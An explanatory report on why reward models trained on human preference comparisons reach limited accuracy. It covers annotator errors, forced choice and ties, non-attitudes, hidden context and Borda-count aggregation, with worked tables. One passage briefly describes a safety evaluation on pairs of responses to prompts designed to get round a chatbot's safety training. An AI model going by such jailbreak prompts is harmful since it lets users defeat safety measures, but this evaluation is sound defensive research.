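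In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model. More data should make up for randomly flipped labels, so these pairs probably had one-sided errors or little to do with what the benchmarks test. Having language models filter the data without human examples added only 0.1 points.

### Whether curation removes mistakes or disagreement

In OpenAI's summarisation work, annotators recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues found that confident labels were more useful than low-confidence ones, but that removing the low-confidence ones made the reward model worse. Removing annotators with lower agreement rates didn't help either.

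That result is compatible with frequent mistakes, provided they are random. A label that is right 65 percent of the time carries about a quarter as much information as one that is right 80 percent of the time, but it is still better than no label. The team's trained annotators also probably made fewer gross errors than a collection of public datasets would contain, so there were fewer to remove.

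Where filtering does raise agreement, it may do so by discarding the pairs that people disagree about. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It started at 0.489. The team then took these steps:

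1. They kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even those were far apart. Kappa rose to 0.843.
2. They dropped the 22 percent of pairs whose average answer rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878.

No annotator had changed an answer. The first step would raise agreement even if the annotators had no preferences, because when five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three always choose the same one. The second step removes pairs where, for instance, two annotators slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second. One of them may have made a mistake, but a close comparison would also produce such a split.

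Filtering test data this way raises measured accuracy without improving the model. If the labels on 30 percent of pairs are random and the model gets 90 percent of the others right, it scores 78 percent on the full set and 90 percent once the random pairs are removed. Filtering training data may teach the model that preferences are more uniform than they are.

The best evidence that curation also corrects real mistakes comes from the pairs that Liu and colleagues discarded. They reversed labels from the discarded pool and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 77.3 to 79.8 percent on Chatbot Arena votes. The filter had no influence on how Chatbot Arena users voted, so many of the discarded labels were probably wrong. However, the filtering models already favoured the reversed labels, so the extra pairs may have helped by reinforcing those models'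 judgments. The team did not check the pool by hand, and it cautions that not every discarded pair was mislabelled.

### AI judges also change their verdicts

Language models don't get tired, but they can also be inconsistent annotators. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict on the same pair. The pairs were deliberately close, and the average was 23.6 percent on the 15 less stable pairs and 2.9 percent on the other 14.

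Some of this variation came from the set-up. The order of the two responses changed at random between runs, so a bias towards one position would look like inconsistency. The judges also ran at a setting that makes their output partly random. When that randomness was set to zero, the rates fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Newer and larger models may be more consistent, but the result shows that a judge can give inconsistent verdicts on close pairs without being hasty or bored.

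Repeating the question removes much of the random variation. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority verdict from all 50 about 95 percent of the time, on average. But repetition can't correct errors that a judge makes consistently. Even after 50 runs each, the two judges reached different majority verdicts on 7 of the 29 pairs. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

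## The view that many comparisons have no better answer

On this view, annotators often have no preference between two responses and pick one because the task requires a choice. The dataset records that pick in the same form as a firm choice. Repeating the question or checking the label doesn't help in these cases, because there is no preference to recover.

Forced choice is common in collecting preference data. For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators had to pick one of two responses and then rate how much better it was, with "negligibly better / unsure" as the weakest rating. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that annotators generally can't report that two responses are incomparable, and concludes that current alignment methods are flawed from the start.

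Many pairs give an annotator little reason to prefer one response over the other. In one of Anthropic's dialogues, somebody wants to buy a man's suit and doesn't know how to begin. One response asks for a price range and the other asks for measurements. A shop assistant would need both answers, and it hardly matters which question comes first. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses this pair to illustrate a tie, because the average margin across ten reward models was only 0.0002.

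People who can declare a tie do so fairly often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of language models that had been compared many times on Chatbot Arena. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent, and it was 21.1 percent when the two models were closely matched.

It takes far more ties than that to explain low accuracy, however. If annotators choose at random on a share t of the pairs, and the reward model is right on a share q of the others, then

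measured accuracy = q(1 − t) + t/2

A model that is right 90 percent of the time when people have a preference would score 85 percent at the median tie rate. Its score would fall to 70 percent only if half the choices were random, and to 60 percent only if three-quarters were. Declared ties also can't explain the low Chatbot Arena scores of 2024, because Frick and colleagues had excluded ties. Absent preferences could explain those scores only if many users with no preference picked a winner instead of declaring a tie. Some probably did, since they lose nothing by it.

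### Four ways to lack a settled preference

Most people would be indifferent between two necklace answers that differ only in whether they say "gift" or "present". The 356-word list and the 53-word reply are more likely to be incomparable, meaning that neither seems better but they don't seem exactly equal either.

An annotator may also answer without having an opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to preference data. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same question months apart gave nearly random answers on several political issues. Respondents may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option changes the results substantially.

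Finally, an annotator may form a preference only when asked for one. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options, so they judge by whatever considerations come to mind. Their choices can then depend on how they are asked. People sometimes choose one option but give the rejected one a higher rating, and they respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate than to a 10 percent death rate. An annotator who has just read several rambling answers might choose the short necklace reply for that reason alone.

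A preference built on the spot can still be informative, unlike a non-attitude, which contains no comparable preference to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable.

### The small-improvement argument

Indifference and incomparability can both produce a 50–50 split, but they differ in what happens when one response gets slightly better. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, considers a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving in which neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a small pay rise for the accountant should make accounting the better choice, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. If the pay rise doesn't do that, the two careers weren't equal.

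The same test works on responses. Suppose an annotator has no preference between the short necklace reply and the long list, but prefers a version of the short reply with a clumsy phrase corrected to the original short reply. An annotator who was indifferent between the original reply and the list should choose the corrected reply over the list, so one who still has no preference found the original reply and the list incomparable.

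Chang further concludes that such items are comparable. She argues that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Whether two responses are on a par or can't be compared makes little difference to a forced choice, since in both cases the annotator has no reason to pick one over the other.

The argument creates a problem for any scalar reward model. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, so the model must give them equal rewards. Suppose also that 73 percent prefer an improved version of A to the original, which corresponds to a margin of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. The improved version must then score 1 higher than B, so the model predicts that 73 percent will prefer it to B. If annotators still split evenly between the improved version and B, no set of single scores fits all three results.

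However, a small improvement may fail to settle a comparison for other reasons. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words such as "better". An annotator might also miss the improvement, since a corrected phrase stands out beside a nearly identical text but is easy to overlook beside a completely different one.

The table sets out what each condition should look like in practice, although real cases will overlap.

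| What the annotator has | The same pair again | One response slightly improved |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Either choice | The improved response wins |
| Incomparability | Either choice | Still no preference |
| No opinion | Either choice | No preference, even over the unimproved version |
| A preference built on the spot | Depends on what comes to mind | Helps if it bears on what comes to mind |

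Experiments on postponed decisions suggest that both indifference and incomparability affect real choices. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off deciding more often when the options had different advantages, and Dhar found in 1997 that people also did this more often when the options were similarly attractive. In a 2022 experiment, people who could defer chose more consistently than people who had to pick. If annotators behave the same way, forcing them to choose adds inconsistent labels that a "no preference" button would have prevented.

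### Accuracy by stated strength of preference

Reward models do much worse when annotators report weaker preferences. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and reported how often each matched held-out choices. The last column gives the margin at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts the helpfulness model's accuracy.

| Annotator's description of the chosen response | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Margin that predicts the helpfulness figure |
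|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% | 1.43 |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% | 0.44 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% | 0.19 |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% | |

Preferences in the bottom category look mostly random. The model would score the observed 54.7 percent on the category's helpfulness pairs if 73 percent of them had no better response and it predicted the rest as well as it predicted the "better" pairs.

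But the same figures could arise if every pair had a better response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choices become less predictable as the margin shrinks, whatever the reason for the variation. If the true margins were those in the table, a model that always identified the better response would match the helpfulness column exactly. When two responses are close, annotators might misread more often or differ more in taste. The reward model might also overlook subtle differences that the annotators noticed. *Llama 2* attributes the decline to annotator subjectivity and reliance on nuanced details, and reports that annotators also agreed less on similar pairs. All of these explanations predict that lower agreement.

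Part of the decline may come from training. Meta changed the loss to require a wider margin on pairs with a stronger stated preference, and found that this improved accuracy mainly on pairs whose responses were more distinct.

Errors in the upper rows are harder to explain by absent preferences. The helpfulness model wrongly predicted about a third of the choices that annotators called "better" and nearly a fifth of those they called "significantly better". Some annotators may have exaggerated weak preferences, but these errors suggest that something besides absent preferences also lowers accuracy. The bottom category combines a tiny preference with uncertainty about which response is better, so it can't show how many annotators had no preference.

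### One greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

More direct evidence comes from people who judged the same thing twice. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening message, saw up to four responses, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

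Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 (20 percent) differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, so the other 71 differences could reflect differences in the text. In 44 of the 65, the same language model had also written both responses. The ratings in these exact repeats differed by an average of 35 points, and the team sorted the repeats into four groups.

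| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

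A stable preference could hardly produce ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting. But the 57 percent is a share of 44 cases that the team selected because the ratings were inconsistent, not of all annotations or even all repeated ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. The greeting alone may account for three of the 44 cases, since three ratings form three pairs.

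An appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate, 55 percent of 43,933 pairs. The pairs in this larger pool appear to be matched by prompt but not by response. People had good reason to score different responses differently, so the higher rate is weak evidence about whether their preferences were stable.

Ghafouri and colleagues' classification depends on their judgement of what somebody could plausibly care about. They coded each case by its content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether different criteria conflicted, and whether a stable preference was plausible. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual exchanges and none of the other 18 cases. They take this strong association as support for their categories, but their coding rules already made it likely. They acknowledge that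 other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a very unstable preference could produce the same ratings as no preference.

The slider may also explain the changing scores. A greeting may look poor beside a warmer one and perfect beside a broken response, so its score can change even if the person's ranking of responses doesn't. A reward model learns from which response scores higher, and a greeting rated 50 could have been the best of its group. Kirk and colleagues warn that a slider adds noise to an individual's ratings. The scores were therefore unstable across repeats, but the person's preferences may not have reversed.

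### Wording and harmfulness ratings

The second dataset contains ratings of prompts alone. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful). The researchers deliberately chose many borderline cases, drawing 64 percent of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this set and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. On those three, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The group's average rating also differed between those wordings, at 79.6 for one and 64.7 for the other. Large differences were much rarer, at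 5 percent, for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

The team then tested whether inconsistent annotators change the majority label, harmful or not. It measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper reports that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts.

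That figure doesn't match the detailed results. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11 percent), and using only the less consistent ones flipped 11. The total of 28, or 18.7 percent, may be the source of the headline figure. Labels on borderline prompts also flip easily, and a flip doesn't show which label was right.

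The measure of inconsistency may also mislabel people who carefully separate mild requests from dangerous ones within a theme as inconsistent, because the prompts in PluriHarms vary widely in severity. The higher ratings from "consistent" people might then reflect a habit of treating everything in an alarming category as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would produce a better reward model.

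### Replies to critics

Ghafouri and colleagues reject the objection that the inconsistent ratings come from people who weren't paying attention. They say inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, and that it varies with content and wording. The dependence on wording is good evidence that carelessness isn't the only cause. But some of the cases classified as non-attitudes could still be inattention, because generic exchanges make up 18 of the 44 exact repeats, and greetings are about as unambiguous as items get.

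Critics might also say that a better statistical model of noise could handle the problem, or that errors average out in large datasets. The team answers that developers should discard non-attitudes but improve the question when people build a preference on the spot. Averaging also fails if the inconsistent ratings are biased in one direction, and the team believes they are biased towards leniency about harm. That belief depends on the disputed measure, although the reactor prompts independently show that wording can shift an average.

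Ghafouri's team estimates that repeating 5 percent of questions would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. The team couldn't find a cheaper way to screen for inconsistent annotators, because demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who they would be.

The team argues that human judgements remain central to safety and personalisation, in reply to the prediction that human feedback will matter less as developers train on answers that software can check. It concedes that researchers do not yet know how common these problems are or how they affect trained models. It also accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

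### What training does with coin-toss labels

A reward model should learn to score two responses equally if annotators choose between them at random. When each response is equally likely to win, the average Bradley-Terry loss at margin d is

average loss = ½ log(1 + e^−d) + ½ log(1 + e^d)

When labels split evenly between two responses, the average logistic loss has slope 1/(1 + e^−d) − ½, where d is the difference between the two rewards. This slope is zero only when d is zero. The loss is 0.69 there, 0.81 at a difference of 1 and 1.13 at a difference of 2. With enough labels for the pair, training therefore pushes the two rewards together.

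Most pairs, however, have only one label. The loss on a single label is log(1 + e^−d), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. This loss keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes a model that can memorise the pair towards a large d. A model that doesn't memorise the pair will instead score the responses using patterns learned from other pairs.

Suppose annotators have no preference in 30 percent of pairs and choose at random, and that long answers win 70 percent of the remaining pairs. If the model can't tell the two kinds of pair apart, it learns that long answers win 64 percent of the time and gives them a margin of 0.58. The margin should be zero where annotators have no preference and 0.85 elsewhere. The model can do better if the pairs without a preference share a recognisable feature, such as both responses being greetings. But *Reward Lightning*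 (2026), which trains reward models for video, reports that standard Bradley-Terry training often leaves sizeable margins between tied videos.

### Models with a tie option

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in the 1960s and 1970s. Rao and Kupper's version of 1967 adds a threshold. As *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains it, a judge who perceives a difference smaller than the threshold can't tell the two competitors apart and declares a tie. If A leads B by a margin d,

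P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^−d)
P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. A larger θ makes ties more common, and setting θ to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Davidson's version of 1970 gives ties a weight of their own:

P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + ν√(e^r(A) × e^r(B)))

The tie probability has the same denominator, with that denominator's last term as the numerator. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that Davidson wanted the odds of A winning rather than B to depend only on their strengths, as they do in the original model but not in Rao and Kupper's version. The table compares the two versions, with θ = 2 and ν = 1 so that equally strong responses tie a third of the time in both.

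| A's lead over B | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 1 | 58% / 27% / 16% | 51% / 31% / 19% |
| 2 | 79% / 15% / 6% | 67% / 24% / 9% |

Liu, Ge and Zhu assumed that people behave as Rao and Kupper describe but have to pick a winner, so they toss a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. An ordinary reward model then learns margins that are too small. At θ = 5, a true margin of 2 shrinks to 1.3. The order of the responses stays the same, so shrinkage alone shouldn't lower pairwise accuracy. But correcting for it raised the accuracy of a very small language model on Anthropic's dialogues from 53.3 to 60.4 percent. The correction may simply have helped a weak model train, since 53.3 percent is far below what other models had achieved on such data.

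Both tie models treat a tie as a sign that two responses are close on a single scale, which suits indifference better than incomparability. *EditReward* (2025), which covers image editing, found that images that tie overall often have opposite strengths. One may follow the instructions better while the other looks better. The paper turns each such tie into two training examples with opposite labels. If a model gave each image only one score, those labels would cancel out and push the difference between the two scores towards zero. A model needs separate scores for the two qualities to represent why neither image wins.

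Few preference datasets record when people rate two responses as tied, so Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models to find ties among Anthropic's more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 70B labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B labelled 3,553, or about 0.5 and 2 percent. These low figures are evidence against widespread indifference, if the models judge as people would, but not against incomparability. The models were asked whether the two responses were equally good, and the right answer for an incomparable pair is no.

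## The view that the text leaves out what the preference depends on

On this view, annotators mostly have firm preferences, but these depend on facts the dataset doesn't record. An annotator who can't choose between the two necklace answers, for example, might choose at once if told whether the shopper is in a hurry.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the missing facts can concern the annotator, the situation or the instructions. People differ in taste and values. They also need different things from an answer, and they rarely explain those needs in a short question. Anthropic instructed its annotators to judge some dialogues by helpfulness and others by harmfulness, but a reward model trained on both kinds doesn't receive the instruction.

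When the text leaves out what a preference depends on, reward models would score badly even if annotators were perfectly reliable. Suppose 65 percent of users always want a short reply to some question and 35 percent always want a long one. Without knowing which user is asking, a reward model can predict at most 65 percent of the preferences correctly, although no label is wrong. A "no preference" option wouldn't help, because every user has a preference.

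### Utility that depends on something unseen

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, put this idea into mathematical form. An annotator values response a at u(a, z), where z stands for everything that affects the judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Once z is fixed, so is the choice. The annotator picks the response with the higher utility, and tosses a coin only if the two are exactly equal. The data doesn't contain z, so a reward model can learn only from choices averaged over it:

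P(a over b) = share of cases where u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share where they are equal

A 70–30 split then means that z favours a in 70 percent of cases.

The definition is very broad. The unseen z could be the annotator's identity, the instructions, the day of the week or a momentary error such as a slip of the mouse. If z adds an independent random amount to the value of each response, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a standard description of noisy choice. Every disagreement between annotators therefore counts as an effect of hidden context. To be distinct from the other explanations of low accuracy, hidden context has to mean something narrower, namely facts that somebody could have recorded and given to the model, such as the user's deadline or the annotator's usual taste.

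### Why Bradley-Terry training ranks by Borda count

A Bradley-Terry reward model has to give each response one score, whatever z is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training then ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating an alternative drawn at random. (The draw can include the response itself, which counts as 50 percent.)

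For the proof, suppose a prompt has n responses and annotators compare every pair equally often. Let s(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) be the Bradley-Terry probability at margin d.

1. Training stops when a small change in r(a) no longer lowers the loss. For comparisons of a with another response c, the slope of the loss is the predicted chance that a wins minus the actual chance, s(r(a) − r(c)) − P(a over c).
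2. These slopes must add up to zero over all the alternatives c. So the sum of s(r(a) − r(c)) equals the sum of P(a over c), which means that a's predicted wins match its actual wins.
3. Add one half to both sides, for the comparison of a with itself. The right side is now n times a's Borda count. The left side is W(r(a)), where W(x) is the sum of s(x − r(c)) over all n responses.
4. W is the same function for every response, and it always rises with x. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward.

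If one response wins every time, its reward grows without limit. A small penalty on large rewards prevents this without changing the ranking.

When no set of scores can reproduce the actual choice probabilities, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to them, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Pairs that appear more often in the data get more weight in that fit.

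*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score. Real datasets often have a single comparison per prompt, and a reward model scores each response partly by what it learned from other prompts. If a prompt has only two responses, the one with the higher Borda count is the one that more people chose.

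### General advice or grant information

The paper's main example is a company whose AI assistant helps students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80 percent of the users might have high incomes. The utilities in the table are invented for illustration.

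| | General advice | Grant information |
|---|---|---|
| Value to high-income users (80%) | 1 | 0 |
| Value to low-income users (20%) | 0 | 10 |
| Average utility | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Users who choose it | 80% | 20% |
| Borda count | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Training gives general advice a reward 1.39 higher than that of grant information, which corresponds to an 80 percent chance of being preferred. A policy trained on this reward will leave the grant out, although grant information has more than twice the average utility of general advice. The reward model correctly predicts the preferences of 80 percent of users, the highest accuracy possible from the text alone. If it also had each user's income, it could reach 100 percent.

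Average utility isn't always the better guide, because it assumes that one person's 10 can be compared with another person's 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the grant example, though, most people would probably want the assistant to mention the money.

More choices of the same kind can't solve the problem, because they don't record how strongly people prefer one response to the other. Suppose everyone values response A at 0, while half the users value response B at 3 and the other half at −1. B's average is 1, so it is the better response. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, B's average would be −1 and it would be the worse response, but users' choices would still split evenly. No method that uses only the choices can identify the better response in both cases.

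Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove a more general version in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), for annotators who choose with some randomness. They also show that a partial correction is possible if the dataset records which choices came from the same person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes. In the standard psychological model of such decisions, people choose faster when the difference matters more to them, so a low-income student's quick vote for the grant would suggest a strong preference, which the vote alone doesn't show.

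Random errors are less harmful in this respect. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if z shifts the value of each response by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution. Ordinary noise often has that form, but income doesn't, because it changes the value of grant information by 10 and of general advice by only 1. Noise and missing facts can therefore produce the same accuracy but train the policy to behave differently.

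### How a third response can reverse a ranking

A Borda count depends on which alternatives are being compared, so adding a response can change the order of the others. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. Each type has its own rewards and chooses between responses by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to them.

| | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average reward | Borda count with two responses | Borda count with all three |
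|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.499 | 0.62 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 0.501 | 0.55 |
| Response 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | – | 0.34 |

With only responses 1 and 2, response 2 is narrowly ahead on both measures. Adding response 3 puts response 1 well ahead, even though neither type of user likes response 3 best. Type A users prefer response 3 to response 2, so response 2 beats response 3 only 63 percent of the time, while response 1 beats it 86 percent of the time.

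The order can also depend on how often each response appears in the data. In a variant where both types value response 3 at 4, raising its share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then looked for the same effect. Changing how often each answer appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 20 percent of the questions. The groups' values came from a statistical model and nobody compared answers in pairs, so this shows only that real differences of opinion can be large enough to cause the problem.

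Reversals like these can lower accuracy as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses and perfectly consistent users:

| | Value to 60% of users | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Response B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Response C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. The best predictions from the text alone would be right 70 percent of the time, averaged over the three pairs. But B has the highest Borda count because it nearly always beats C, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A and gets that pair right only 40 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 63 percent. Every user in this example has a preference and reports it correctly, and a model given each user's group would score 100 percent. Leaving out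 the group accounts for 30 points of the shortfall, and the way training combines the votes accounts for the other seven.

Voting theorists have long known that Borda's rule can reject an option that would beat every other option head to head, and that it rewards tactical voting. An annotator can help a favourite response by voting against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is the better of the two.

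The distortion may often be small. In a simulation, Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's dialogues with the choices of three imaginary types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on the anonymous choices ranked 89.6 percent of test pairs in the same order as the average of the three types' rewards. A model trained on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9 percent.

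### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. In one version it gives a mean m and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that people value very differently should get a large σ. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed scores. The team summarises each model with a number called r², the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. It is 1 if the text settles every score, and falls as the ranges widen.

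They tested the method on Anthropic's dialogues, using the helpfulness and harmlessness instructions as the hidden context. Most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so models could at first infer from the prompt which instruction the annotator had followed. They then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction, so that the prompt no longer revealed the instruction.

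| Training labels | r², mean and deviation | r², ten fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but their r² values for the same data differ so much that a single r² can't measure how much context a dataset lacks. Random labelling errors would also widen the ranges, so a low r² doesn't show that the dataset is missing a fact that could have been recorded.

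Detecting the mixture hardly helped the models predict choices. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels matched 68.2 percent of held-out helpfulness choices, compared with 68.4 and 66.2 percent for the two distributional versions. The theory implies this result, because a wide range shows that people differ but not which side a particular annotator is on.

The ranges did help with safety. The team assembled 187 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response to a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The ordinary model scored the unsafe response higher in 25 percent of the pairs. When the team scored each response by the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that divide opinion, the share fell to 20 percent for one distributional version and 13 percent for the other.

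### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences*, the source of the necklace example, provides the most direct evidence on why real annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people compared each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. The full version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those that Nvidia left out of its release because annotators disagreed too much.

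A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had reported only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten possible causes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes. The last column is this report's own interpretation of the team's categories.

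| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What the disagreement probably reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Missing context or taste |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Missing context |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Mostly taste |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Values or taste |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Values or instructions |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Mostly annotator error |
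| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Missing context |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Values or instructions |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Partly annotator error |

Underspecified prompts are the clearest case of missing context. One user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, which is a database program. One response describes itself as a server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Another sentence from the user would probably have shown which response they wanted. Similarly, how complex an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be depends on how much physics the reader knows. But an extra sentence would not settle which of two recipes for refried beans better imitates Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", because predicting that choice would require knowing the annotator's taste.

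The team notes that errors in a response can be hard to spot, and that people who do spot them may still disagree about how much they matter. Only missing an error is a mistake by the annotator.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75 percent of disagreements involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts, and that most disagreement therefore reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. Missing facts about the user's situation explain a smaller share. Underspecified prompts and complexity together affect at most 32 percent of diverging pairs in either dataset. Verbosity, the most common cause, could reflect either missing context or personal preference, since one annotator may imagine a user in a hurry while another likes short answers.

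The evidence against annotator error is also indirect. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, not from the annotators' own explanations. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check their consistency, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. They report causes only for pairs on which annotators diverged, but many pairs that annotators agree about must also differ in length or format. If an annotator carelessly chose the wrong response in such a pair, the error would look like a disagreement over style.

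The number of diverging pairs does not rule out carelessness either. If everyone had the same preferences but recorded the wrong choice 12 percent of the time, four annotators would disagree on about 40 percent of pairs, which is close to the MultiPref figure. This calculation ignores ties and slight preferences.

Most of the prompts in both datasets came from real users, so the annotators also lacked the missing context and had to guess what somebody else wanted. An annotator who imagines a hurried shopper today may imagine a patient one next week and choose differently, in which case the preference isn't firm. Hidden context is a more natural explanation for votes on Chatbot Arena, where people write their own prompts and know what they need.

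### Rewards on tied and contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether reward models' predictions are less confident when annotators judge two responses to be tied or disagree about which is better. For each pair, they recorded the model's predicted probability that people would prefer the response it scored higher. On a true tie, this probability should be close to 50 percent.

| Reward model and test pairs | Annotators agree on a winner | Annotators agree on a tie |
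|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, MultiPref | 84% | 76% |
| Trained on the majority choice, MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
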